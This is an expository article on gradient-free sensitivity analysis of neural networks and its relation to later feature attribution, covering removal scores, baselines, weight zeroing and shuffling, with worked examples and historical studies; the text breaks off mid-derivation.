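# Gradient-free sensitivity analysis of neural networks and its relation to later feature attribution

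## Trained networks and the question of which inputs they use

Sensitivity analysis of a neural network is the study of how the network's output changes when its inputs change. The networks discussed here take a list of numbers, such as a patient's blood test results or a company's financial ratios, and return a number, such as the probability of disease or bankruptcy. Each input variable is called a feature. From the late 1980s, researchers who had trained such networks wanted to know which features the networks used. One way to find out was to remove a feature, usually by setting it to zero, then run the network again and record the change in output. This method is gradient-free because it only requires running the network forward on altered inputs, without computing derivatives.

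Many later feature attribution methods, which assign each feature a number meant to account for one output, are also based on removing features. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fitted 26 existing explanation methods into one framework based on this step, and noted that researchers had developed them "with some degree of independence". Whether the methods of the 1980s and 1990s led to the later ones or only resemble them is a historical question, separate from whether any of these methods gives right answers.

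The early interest in which inputs a network uses was practical. An expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, can list the rules that led to a conclusion. The 1991 article *Neural Nets Tell Why* pointed out that a neural network holds only numerical weights, which are hard to translate into an explanation, and proposed sensitivity analysis as a way to learn more about the network.

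### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feedforward network consists of units arranged in layers, and numbers pass through it in one direction only. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), which describes a software package for sensitivity analysis, gives the standard account. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units.

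The following network has three features, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)

y = h1 + 2·h2

The weights into hidden unit h1 are 2 and −1. The weights into hidden unit h2 are 1 and 1, with a bias of −1. The output is h1 + 2h2. The activation function max(0, ·) leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For the input (1, 1, 1), the first hidden unit's sum is 2·1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so h1 = 1. The second unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so h2 = 1. The output is y = 1 + 2·1 = 3.

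The weights in this example are given, but in practice they are found by training. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples with known answers and measures how far the outputs are from those answers, for instance by the sum of squared differences. This measure is called the error, or loss, and its value on the training examples is the training error. Backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, works backwards from the output layer to find how each weight contributed to the error, then changes the weights slightly to reduce it. These steps are repeated many times.

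Backpropagation uses derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. Sensitivity analysis often holds the weights fixed and uses the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in that feature. From here on, "gradient" means the derivative with respect to the features. If x1 rises from 1 to 1.01 in the example, h1 rises from 1 to 1.02 and y rises from 3 to 3.02, so the gradient for x1 at that input is 2.

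### Why reading the weights is not enough

The weights determine everything the network computes, but their size alone may not show how much a feature matters. In the small network, the second feature, x2, lowers h1 and raises h2. Multiplying the weights along each path from x2 to the output gives −1 for the path through h1 and 2 for the path through h2. If the signs of these products are ignored, they add up to 3, against 2 each for x1 and x3, and x2 ranks as the most important feature. With the signs kept, the total for x2 is 1, and it ranks last.

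The weights also do not show which units are active. At the input (0, 1, 1), the sum for the first hidden unit is −1, so h1 = 0. From there, x1 can rise to 0.5 without changing the output, although its weight of 2 is the largest in the hidden layer.

In *Skeletonization*, a paper about trimming superfluous units from trained networks, Mozer and Smolensky objected to judging a unit's importance by the size of its weights. The effects of a unit's large weights may cancel. The units that receive its signal may be near saturation, the flat part of the activation function, where even a large input changes little, or they may have only small weights leading onward. The unit's own activity may also vary so little across examples that a constant could replace it.

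Mozer and Smolensky also built an example in which the weights are a misleading guide to which inputs matter. The network had four inputs, A to D, one hidden unit and one output. In the ten training patterns, the inputs' correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0, and input A alone was enough for perfect performance. Averaged over 100 training runs from different random starting weights, the weights from the inputs to the hidden unit were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, the same order as the correlations. They then computed each input's "relevance", the error without the input minus the error with it. It was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other three.

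The average weights suggest why. Every input is either −1 or 1, so, ignoring the bias, A moves the hidden unit's sum by 3.15 in one direction or the other, while B, C and D together can move it by at most 2.07. A therefore always decides the sign of the sum, and the others only change its size somewhat. The task shows that an input can have a weight more than a third the size of the largest one even though removing that input makes almost no difference. It doesn't show how often weights mislead in practice, because it is tiny and Mozer and Smolensky designed it to make this point.

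Both approaches remained in the literature in the following years. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey, contrasts scores based on changes in the network's output or error with scores based on the size of a feature's weights. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) later examined the weight-based scores on simulated data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. In that period, "saliency" meant any importance score for a weight, a unit or an input, and the saliency map, which shows the gradient at each pixel of an image, came later.

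### Four questions behind the word "importance"

Mozer and Smolensky measured a change in error, whereas the calculations with the three-feature network concerned its output. The word "importance" covers both quantities and others. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish its meanings by asking what would have to be true, under each, for a feature to have no importance. Four questions need to be kept separate.

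A network relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one input. Whether it does so doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct or how often different inputs appear in the data.

Testing whether a network's accuracy depends on a feature requires the correct answers. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) replace each example's value of the feature with that of another, independently drawn example, then divide the resulting loss by the ordinary loss. They call this ratio "model reliance", using "reliance" more narrowly than above. A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that accuracy does not depend on the feature. The ratio can be below 1, for example when a model treats a feature as positively correlated with the outcome but the true correlation is negative.

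Removing an input can change a network's output without changing its accuracy. Suppose a network gives a sick patient a 95% probability of disease with a certain blood test as an input and 80% without it. If any probability above 50% counts as a diagnosis, the network is right both times. But if all of a fixed network's outputs stay the same, its error cannot change.

A model's accuracy can depend on a feature that carries no information about the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the outcome and the feature x1 are independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A second feature, x2, is an exact copy of x1, and the model computes x1 − x2. On real data the model always returns 0, and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 stops the two features from cancelling and raises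 the expected error to 3. This happens partly because shuffling produces pairs of values that never occur together in the real data. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes another software package, accordingly treats scores based on loss as measures of reliance under a particular intervention, such as shuffling or refitting, rather than of statistical dependence in general.

To test whether a retrained network could do without a feature, one trains a second network on data without that feature and compares the two networks' errors. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" and note that it does not measure how much either network relies on the feature, because it compares two different models.

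An experiment by Mozer and Smolensky shows that a trained network can use many more inputs than its task requires. The task was to tell eastbound from westbound trains in a set of drawings, using seven features such as the length of a car or the colour of its wheels. Two features are enough, but six of the seven are partly correlated with the direction, and the trained network used nearly all the inputs. Mozer and Smolensky then removed the least relevant input, retrained the network, and repeated this until two inputs remained. In all 100 replications, the remaining pair was sufficient. It was either long car and triangular load, or open car and white wheels. Since these pairs do not overlap, no single feature was necessary for a retrained network.

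*Performing Feature Selection with Multilayer Perceptrons* argues that irrelevant inputs may interact with the others in complex ways, so a network trained with them cannot be expected to show which ones they are. As a simple remedy, it proposes retraining without the candidate input. This is good advice for choosing the next network's inputs, but it is less useful for finding out what the present network does, because retraining replaces the network being studied.

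Shuffling a feature's values and refitting the model without that feature can also rank features differently on ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days. Both procedures put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six features, but in different orders.

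Saying that a feature matters in the world could mean that it is statistically associated with the outcome, or that changing it would change the outcome. A barometer reading helps predict rain, but moving the needle doesn't cause rain. A feature can also be unassociated with the outcome on its own but informative in combination with another. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coins and an outcome that is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it.

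The right question depends on who is asking, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by comparing two versions of an attribution method. The first version credits only features that the model uses, while the second also credits features correlated with them. On a data set of loans, Chen and colleagues let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the first version. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version recovered more of the 40. The first version therefore suits a refused applicant, who has to deal with the bank's model as it stands, and the second suits a biologist, who wants to find the genes and cares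 little about any particular model.

Another reason not to infer facts about the world from a single network is that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the range of model reliance, from lowest to highest, across all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. If even the lowest value is large, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. A wide range means that reliance on the feature depends partly on which model the analyst happened to train.

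### Local and global scores

A local score concerns one example, such as one patient or one image, while a global score is an average over a data set. Averaging can lose information, as in the three-feature network. At (1, 1, 1), raising x2 by 0.1 lowers h1 to 0.9 and raises h2 to 1.1, so the output rises from 3 to 3.1. At (1, 0.5, 0), the second hidden unit is inactive, and the same increase lowers the output from 1.5 to 1.4. The two changes average to zero, even though the network responds to x2 in both cases. Averaging the sizes of the changes avoids this cancellation and gives 0.1, but loses their direction. Chen and colleagues ranked their genes by the average size of the changes.

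An average also understates a dependence that is decisive but rare. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on 16 input patterns, one of which was an exception to a simple rule. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and had an estimated relevance of 1.49, while another came to handle the exception and had an estimated relevance of 0.17. The low figure is a fair summary of the second unit's relevance across the whole set, but it doesn't show that the network would get the exception wrong without that unit.

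Raskutti and colleagues use "global" in a stricter sense, calling a feature globally irrelevant to a function only if it has no effect at any possible input, including inputs that do not occur in the data. Such a feature has no effect near any given example, so the gradient with respect to it is zero there. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, x1 has no effect on y near (0, 1, 1) but a large effect near (1, 1, 1). A feature can therefore have a local score of zero at one input and still strongly affect the output at others.

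Anyone who can run a trained network can change one input and see how the output changes. What can we learn from this about which features the network relies on?

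## Setting an input to zero and recording the change

Suppose a trained network takes a list of features, x, and returns one number, f(x). The removal score of feature i for that input is

removal score = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to 0)

The method sets one feature to zero and leaves the other features and the trained weights unchanged. The score is positive if the output falls and negative if it rises. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper about learning from delayed rewards, calls this method "Input Zeroing" and describes it as the simplest way to find what an input contributes to an output. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance measure makes the same comparison using the error instead of the output.

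The calculation for one input takes four steps:

1. Run the network on x and record f(x).
2. Set one feature to zero, leave the others alone, run the network again and subtract the new output from f(x).
3. Put the feature's original value back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other feature.

The small network with hidden units h1 and h2 returns 3 for the input (1, 1, 1). Setting x1 to zero turns off h1 and leaves h2 at 1, so the output drops to 2. Setting x2 to zero raises h1 to 2 but turns off h2, so the output also drops to 2. Setting x3 to zero turns off h2 and leaves h1 at 1, so the output drops to 1. The removal scores of x1, x2 and x3 are therefore 1, 1 and 2.

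These scores sum to 4, but setting all three features to zero at once lowers the output by only 3, from 3 to 0. Unit h2 contributes only when x2 and x3 are both nonzero, so removing either one eliminates its whole contribution of 2, and the sum counts that contribution twice. In h1, removing x1 lowers the output by 1 and removing x2 raises it by 1. These effects cancel, so the sum leaves out the contribution of 1 that h1 loses when every feature is zero. The sum therefore overstates h2's contribution by 2 and understates h1's by 1, which makes it 1 too high.

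The mismatch cannot arise in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Each score is the coefficient times the feature's value, so the scores add up exactly to the effect of zeroing every feature. A network's removal scores are not shares of the output, so the fact that x3's score is half of the total does not show that x3 accounts for half of the 3.

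Skipping step 3, so that each feature stays at zero when the next is removed, would make the scores add up to 3, but they would depend on the order of removal. Removing x1, then x2, then x3 gives them scores of 1, 2 and 0, respectively. Removing them in reverse order gives x1 a score of 2, x2 a score of −1 and x3 a score of 2.

For d features, the procedure takes d + 1 runs per example, or N(d + 1) runs for N examples. *RUDDER* treats the need for a separate run per feature as the method's problem. With 20 features and 706 examples, the total is 14,826 runs, which is little computation for a small network. A single 10,000-pixel image needs 10,001 runs, usually of a much larger network. Removing every possible group of features would take more than a million runs per example with only 20 features. Removing one feature at a time takes far fewer runs, but it misses effects that appear only when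 several features change together. For example, if either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, both score zero.

### Output or error, signed or absolute

A global removal score averages the local scores over a data set, using either their signed or absolute values. This choice changes the ranking of the inputs in the small network.

| Input | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
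|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average with signs | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of sizes | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With signs, x2 appears to have no effect. Without them, it ties with the other two.

The score for x3 at (1, 1, 0) is 0 because x3 was already zero, so removing it changes nothing. This lowers the average score of features that are usually zero, such as a symptom that few patients have. If 5% of patients have the symptom and removing it changes the output by 0.6 in each of them, the average change over all patients is 0.03, mostly because the symptom is rare.

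The analyst must also choose where to read the output. Many networks that return a probability pass their final sum y through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. If the small network did this, its output for (1, 1, 1) would be 0.95. Removing x1 or x2 would lower it to 0.88, and removing x3 would lower it to 0.73. The scores would be about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.22, making x3's score about three times x1's, compared with twice before the logistic function. The ranking stays the same within one example because the logistic function always rises with y. Averaging over examples may change the ranking, since the same change in y shifts the probability more when it is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1.

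Scores can also measure the change in error, with the subtraction reversed so that a positive score means the feature helps. Mike Lawrence (2009) described the global version in *find the important inputs to the neural network model in "nnet" package*, a reply on a mailing list for users of the statistical language R to someone who wanted to find the most effective inputs to a network. Lawrence suggested measuring performance on a test set, then setting one input to zero throughout the set and measuring again. Performance should suffer more when the input is more important. Lawrence introduced this as "one thought" and cited no earlier work. Evidently, someone could suggest the method as common sense twenty years after the first experiments, so we should be cautious about inferring that one method derives from another because the two are similar.

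The output and error versions can disagree about which feature has the largest effect. Suppose the correct answer for (1, 1, 1) is 2. The small network returns 3, a squared error of 1. Removing either x1 or x2 alone changes the output to 2, the correct answer, so both features have an error score of −1. Removing x3 changes the output the most, to 1, but this is as far from the correct answer as 3 was, so x3 has an error score of 0.

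A nonzero removal score on a single example, whether it measures the change in output or in error, is enough to show that the network relies on the feature. A score of zero on every example in a data set does not rule this out, because the feature could matter at inputs or values that nobody tried. The size of a score is harder to interpret than the fact that it is nonzero, partly because the size depends on what zero means on the feature's scale.

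### Zeroing inputs in chemical models

Chemists in the 1990s had a particular reason to want such scores, because trained networks lacked the coefficient for each variable that they got from partial least squares (PLS). PLS, which they already used, is a linear method that condenses many correlated measurements into a few weighted combinations and predicts the outcome from those. In *A novel method for examination of the variable contribution to computational neural network models*, Nord and Jacobsson (1998) set each input of their networks to zero in turn and compared the results with the same variables' contributions in PLS models.

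They used three data sets. The first concerned chiral separation, which separates molecules that are mirror images of each other. The second related the three-dimensional structure of compounds to their retention, which is how long a separating column holds them. The third came from secondary ion mass spectrometry, in which a beam knocks ions off a surface and an instrument sorts them by mass.

Besides zeroing the inputs, Nord and Jacobsson calculated a linear regression coefficient for each one to find the direction of its effect. A removal score has a sign, but that sign depends on the feature's value as well as on the network's response to it. For example, if a model's output rises by 2 for every unit of a feature, and the feature is 1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, the removal scores are 2 and −2, which average to 0. Averaging their absolute values gives the right strength,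 2, and a regression coefficient gives the direction.

The remedy works less well when a feature raises the network's output at some inputs and lowers it at others, as x2 does in the small network, because one coefficient per variable can represent only one direction for the whole data set.

Nord and Jacobsson found that the networks and the PLS models agreed closely for the retention and mass spectrometry data. For the chiral separation data, which they describe as nonlinear, the contributions differed.

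The agreement between two quite different models about which variables matter is some evidence for the method, since it would be surprising if arbitrary numbers matched the PLS results twice. But both models learned from the same measurements, so they could share a mistake about the chemistry, and the PLS results don't show what the network computes. The disagreement is harder to interpret. A network can use a variable in ways that a linear model cannot represent, and in that case a good score should differ from the PLS contribution. A bad score would differ too, so telling them apart requires data for which the right answer is known.

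### Zeroing the weights

In *Algorithmic approaches for studies of variable influence, contribution and selection in neural networks*, Andersson, Åberg and Jacobsson (2000) generated synthetic data sets from mathematical functions, trained networks on them and checked whether the networks' apparent use of each variable matched the function behind the data.

One of their two methods sets weights to zero instead of inputs. It works through the connections between the input variables and the first hidden layer of a trained network, and they call it sequential zeroing of weights. If it removes all the weights leading out of a feature, it is the same operation as setting the feature to zero. Each hidden unit in the first layer receives the sum

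bias + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd

where w1 to wd are the weights from the d features to that unit. Feature i enters the sum only through the product wi·xi, which is zero if either factor is zero. Every hidden unit therefore receives the same sum whichever of the two the analyst sets to zero, and everything further along the network is the same too. This holds for every input, any activation function and any number of later layers, as long as the feature has no other route into the network.

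The equality also saves computation. In a network with 20 features, ten hidden units and one output, a full run takes 210 multiplications, 200 of them in the first layer. An analyst who keeps the 200 products from the first run can remove a feature by subtracting its ten products from the hidden units' sums, then recomputing the activations and the output, which takes ten multiplications.

Zeroing one weight at a time can reveal more than zeroing an input. In the small network at (1, 1, 1), removing only the weight from x2 to h1 raises the output from 3 to 4, while removing only the weight from x2 to h2 lowers it to 1. The removal score of 1 for x2 is therefore the sum of a contribution of −1 through h1 and 2 through h2. The contributions add up here because the output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden units. They may not add up if the output passes through a logistic function or the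 network has more layers.

In a review of ways to interpret networks, Greene's *The Consumer Prototype* (2013) describes Nord and Jacobsson's method of zeroing inputs as an estimate of how deleting weights affects prediction error. Greene links the method to Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, two techniques for removing unnecessary weights from a network. Those techniques calculate the effect of a deletion from theory, whereas Andersson and colleagues measured it by experiment. The link is plausible because deleting an input has the same effect as deleting the weights attached to it. However, it is weak evidence of where Nord and Jacobsson got the idea, since Greene was writing 15 years later, for a project on consumer behaviour.

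The other method that Andersson and colleagues proposed, systematic variation of variables, moves one input through a range of values while the others either stay constant or change in step with it. This produces a curve, whereas removal produces a single number. In the small network with x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, the output falls from 2 to 1 as x2 rises from 0 to 1, then climbs back to 2 as x2 rises to 2. The removal score of x2 at the input (1, 2, 0) compares only the two ends of this curve, so it is zero even though the output depends on x2. Repeating the exercise with x3 = 1 also shows that the effect of x2 depends on x3, because the output then climbs in a straight line from 2 to 4 over the same range.

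Andersson and colleagues reported that what their methods revealed about the variables closely resembled the nature of the functions that generated the data. They concluded that networks often thought of as black boxes "can be highly transparent".

A match with the generating function is better evidence than agreement with PLS, because the function does not depend on another fitted model. The comparison tests both whether the network learned the function and whether the method describes the network correctly. A close match suggests both, but a poor match would not have shown which had failed. Synthetic functions also give limited support for a claim as strong as "highly transparent", because the experimenter decides how many variables matter and how far they overlap.

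They then applied the methods to three real data sets, where they had no generating function to check the results against. Among other things, they learned about the effect of regularising the inputs with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original variables. When a network's inputs are principal components, a removal score applies to a combination of measurements and has to be traced back to assess any single measurement.

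Andersson and colleagues also suggested using their results to guide feature selection. This requires more care than interpretation does, because the scores describe the current network, not a retrained one. In sequential backward selection, the analyst starts with all the features and repeatedly discards the one with the lowest score. After each discard, the analyst can either score the remaining features on the old network or retrain first. *Performing Feature Selection with Multilayer Perceptrons* examined this choice as one of the two questions in its experiments.

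### A network for diagnosing heart attacks

William Baxt trained networks to recognise heart attacks among patients who arrived at an emergency department with chest pain. *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (Baxt, 1990) reports on 356 such patients, 120 of whom had had a heart attack. Baxt trained a network on a random half of each group and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified 92% of the patients with heart attacks and 96% of those without. When he excluded patients whose electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) showed signs of a heart attack, the network still identified 80% of the remaining heart attacks.

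In that last test, Baxt removed patients and left the features in place, so it was not a feature-removal experiment. The result shows that the network could often make the diagnosis when the electrocardiogram did not reveal it, but not how much the network relied on the electrocardiogram in patients whose electrocardiogram did reveal the diagnosis.

In 1992, Baxt published an analysis in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* of the clinical variables driving the decisions of a neural network trained to identify myocardial infarction (heart attack). Baxt (1993), *A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction*, described an experiment on 706 input patterns from patients with chest pain. The network used 20 clinical variables. Baxt changed single variables in these patterns and recorded how much the output changed.

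For 8 of the 20 variables, the effects were bimodal, clustering around two separate values. Baxt attributed this to the same variable carrying very different diagnostic weight in different patterns. An average describes such a variable poorly. If a finding changes the output by 0.05 in half of the patients and by 0.45 in the other half, its global score is 0.25, even though no patient's output changes by that amount.

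Two clusters can also be an artifact of how the findings are coded. If a network receives 1 for a finding that is present and 0 for one that is absent, setting the finding to zero has no effect in patients who lack it. Those patients form a cluster at exactly zero, and the patients who have the finding form another, even if the finding has the same effect on everyone. Computing the output for every patient both with the finding present and with it absent avoids this problem.

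The logistic function could also cause the effects to differ between patients. Suppose a finding adds 2 to the final sum in every patient. Removing it lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 in a borderline patient whose sum is 1, but only from 0.99 to 0.95 in a patient whose sum is 5. The effects differ by a factor of about 11. In a follow-up, *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction* (1994), Baxt traced the differing effects to the values of the other inputs. This fits his explanation, but on its own it would also fit the logistic one, because the other inputs also determine where a patient's sum falls on the logistic curve. Measuring the changes before the logistic function is applied would distinguish the two explanations.

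Baxt had independent evidence that nonlinear relationships mattered. The 1993 article compared the network with a linear one that had the same number of inputs. On 350 test patterns, the nonlinear network made 9 errors and the linear network made 21. The ratio of their residual variances, the variance their predictions left unexplained, was 0.726. Baxt described this as apparently the first demonstration that nonlinear logic could improve clinical decisions. The comparison supports the claim that a network free to combine the findings nonlinearly was more accurate on these patients, but it doesn't identify which findings were responsible. Changing single variables provides some evidence about that, but it measures effects on the network's output, so it cannot show which nonlinear responses made the diagnoses more accurate.

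They also do not show what causes heart attacks, or even what predicts them. Some of the relationships that Baxt found in the network differed from what doctors knew about the signs of a heart attack, and he suggested that the network might owe its accuracy to them. That is possible, but a network can be accurate overall and still respond to a particular finding in a way that is useless or wrong, so each unexpected relationship would need checking against patients' outcomes.

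For a fixed network and a fixed patient, the removal score has no statistical uncertainty, because the same inputs and weights always give the same result. Uncertainty arises when generalising to other patients or to other networks trained on similar data. Baxt and White (1995), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects*, studied this problem for the heart-attack network. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the original data, with replacement, and repeats a calculation on each to see how much the result varies. If the network stays fixed, the resulting interval covers only variation from the choice of patients. To cover differences between trained networks as well, one has to train a new network on each sample.

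## The value that stands for an absent input

A trained network has a fixed number of inputs and cannot run without a number for each one. An analyst who "removes" a feature therefore always replaces it with something else. The replacement is the baseline, and zero is only one possible choice. With a baseline bi for feature i, the removal score becomes

removal score = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to bi)

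In a linear model, f(x) = c + w1·x1 + … + wd·xd, the constant and the other features' terms are the same in both runs, so they cancel. This leaves

removal score = wi·xi − wi·bi = wi·(xi − bi)

The score is the weight times the feature's distance from its baseline. A feature that equals its baseline therefore scores zero. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel scores zero even when it belongs to the object the network recognised.

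The meaning of zero also depends on the scale. Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to a risk score for every degree Celsius of body temperature. For a patient at 39 °C, setting the temperature to zero gives a removal score of 3.9. If the analyst switches to kelvin and lowers the constant c by 27.3, the model makes the same predictions, but the removal score becomes 31.2. In Fahrenheit, with the weight and constant adjusted to match, it is 5.7. Zero is the freezing point of water in Celsius, absolute zero in kelvin and about −18 °C in Fahrenheit. With a baseline of 37 °C, converted to each scale, the score is always 0.2 because the feature and its baseline change together.

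In a network with hidden units, the baseline can also change the ranking. The small network from earlier outputs 3 at the input (1, 1, 1).

| Feature replaced | Output with baseline 0 | Score | Output with baseline 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With a baseline of zero, x3 ranks first and the other two tie. With a baseline of 0.5, x1 ties with x3 and x2 comes last. In a linear model, moving every baseline halfway towards the input would halve every score and leave the ranking unchanged. The score of x1 does not halve here because h1 reaches zero by the time x1 falls to 0.5, so lowering x1 further has no effect. Both rankings are correct, but they compare the same input with different alternatives, so a removal score means little unless the analyst states the baseline.

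### Bond ratings and the average as a baseline

In 1991, John Moody and Joachim Utans proposed using each feature's average to stand for an absent input. They applied the idea in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks* to corporate bond ratings, which grade the risk that a firm will fail to pay its lenders. Outsiders did not know exactly which variables the agency Standard & Poor's used, so Moody and Utans trained networks to predict its ratings from 10 financial ratios for each of 196 firms. They coded the ratings as whole numbers from 2 for the riskiest firms to 19 for the safest, and rescaled the ratios to lie between 0 and 1.

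Their sensitivity measure for ratio i is

Si = (1/N) · Σj [SEj(x̄i) − SEj(xij)]

where N is the number of firms, xij is the value of ratio i for firm j, and x̄i is the average of that ratio over all the firms. SEj is the squared error for firm j, first with the average in place of the ratio and then with the ratio itself. This is a global removal score based on error. Moody and Utans computed it on the training data without retraining.

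Moody and Utans used five-fold cross-validation to choose the size of the network. They split the firms into five groups, trained on four and measured the error on the fifth, repeated this until each group had been held out once, and averaged the errors. The average error was lowest with three hidden units, which gave a network of 37 weights, including biases. They then deleted ratios in order of increasing sensitivity, and the cross-validation error was lowest with eight ratios left. Each ratio is connected to all three hidden units, so dropping two ratios removed six weights.

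Separately, they pruned individual weights from the full network with Optimal Brain Damage. This time the minimum came after nine deletions. Five of these weights belonged to the two ratios that the sensitivity analysis had already eliminated. The final network omitted all ten weights that one or both procedures had removed, and kept 27.

The cross-validation error fell about 6%, from 1.807 for the full network to 1.697 for the final one. The training error rose slightly, from 1.320 to 1.356, as expected with fewer weights to adjust. Four of the ten deleted weights came from weight pruning alone, so the 6% drop doesn't isolate the effect of dropping two ratios. Moody and Utans show the error after input pruning only as a curve. They also used cross-validation to choose the hidden units, the inputs and the weights, so the lowest error they found is probably somewhat optimistic. The result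 suggests that a retrained network could do without two of the ratios, but they don't compare the average with zero, so it doesn't show which is the better baseline.

Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, later argued against zero by pointing out that training sets each hidden unit's bias to suit the inputs' usual values. Suppose a feature is always close to 100 and enters a hidden unit with a weight of 0.1. It contributes about 10 to the unit's sum, and training may have given the unit a bias of about −10 to keep the sum in a useful range. Setting the feature to zero removes the 10 but leaves the −10, and the unit may shut off for every example. Moody added that the problem disappears if the analyst centres each feature on zero before training, because zero is then the average.

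In 1995, Utans, Moody and colleagues did this in a network that forecast the growth of US industrial production 12 months ahead. They had 480 months of data and 48 centred candidate inputs, and they used the sensitivity measure to discard 35 of them. The smaller network predicted the test months better than the full one. But they had drawn the test months at random from the same 40 years, so most of them had close neighbours in the training data, which made the test easier than forecasting a future year. Many of the inputs were also filtered versions of about ten original series, so they were bound to be correlated, and Moody had acknowledged that the measure neglects correlations between inputs.

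### Does averaging remove a feature's influence?

Moody and Utans state that replacing a variable with its average removes its influence on the network's output. In one sense any constant does this, because a ratio with the same value for every firm cannot account for differences in output between firms. In a linear model, using the average also leaves the mean prediction unchanged, because the scores wi·(xi − x̄i) average to zero over the data set. Any other constant shifts the mean prediction unless the weight is zero.

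This can fail when the network has hidden units. Suppose that in the small network x1 = 1, x3 = 0, and x2 is 0 in half of the examples and 2 in the other half. The output is 2 in both halves, but it drops to 1 when x2 is set to its average value of 1. x2 therefore gets a removal score of 1 in every example, even though it made no difference to the outputs on the actual data. The score does show that the network responds to x2 somewhere, but it is wrong as a measure of what x2 was contributing, because setting x2 to its average introduced an effect instead of removing one.

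The average may also be a value that no example has. If a symptom is coded 1 when present and 0 when absent, and 5% of patients have it, the average is 0.05.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that replacing pixels in an image with the mean, or with any fixed value, does not necessarily remove information. If someone paints over a bird in uniform grey, the grey patch still has the bird's outline.

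### Noise, sweeps and borrowed values

Some methods avoid choosing a single constant. Pizarroso and colleagues describe one that they attribute to Scardi and Harding (1999). It adds random noise to one feature's value instead of replacing it, holds the other features constant and records the change in error. The result depends on how much noise the analyst adds, and the same amount may be negligible for a feature measured in thousands but overwhelming for one that runs from 0 to 1.

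Sovan Lek and colleagues developed the profile method in the mid-1990s for models in ecology. The R-bloggers post *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks* describes a version for R. As in Andersson and colleagues' systematic variation of variables, the analyst moves one feature through its range, by default in 100 steps, while every other feature stays at its minimum. The analyst then repeats the sweep with the other features at their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles and at their maximum, which gives six curves for each feature.

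The profile method needs a baseline for every feature except the one under study. Because it raises those other features together, it omits many combinations. In the small network, with each feature running from 0 to 1, the curve for x2 is flat when x1 and x3 are both at their minimum, and rises from 2 to 3 when both are at their maximum. The method never combines a high x1 with a low x3, where raising x2 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Some of the combinations it does use may be impossible, such as a lake with both the lowest recorded temperature and the least ice. Pizarroso and colleagues cite a modification by Beck (2018) that makes unlikely combinations rarer by clustering the training examples and holding the other features at the centre of each cluster.

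Shuffling instead replaces an input's value with its value in another example, as Fisher and colleagues' model reliance does, so every replacement is a value that occurs in the data. Leo Breiman introduced shuffling for random forests in 2001. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a general form in which the score is the new loss minus the original loss, rather than their ratio. In the case where x2 is either 0 or 2, shuffling gives x2 a score of zero, which is consistent with the outputs on the data, whereas averaging gave it 1.

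A shuffled value can still fit poorly with the other features of its new example. Conditional replacement addresses this by drawing a value that is likely given those features. If a patient is 180 cm tall, for instance, the replacement weight comes from people of about that height. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008, and Zintgraf and colleagues used the idea on images in 2017. However, the analyst usually needs a second model to estimate which values are likely.

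A linear model shows how far these choices differ. Let r be the model's error on an example, meaning the correct answer minus the output. Replacing x by b changes the error to r + w·(x − b), whose square is

r² + 2·r·w·(x − b) + w²·(x − b)²

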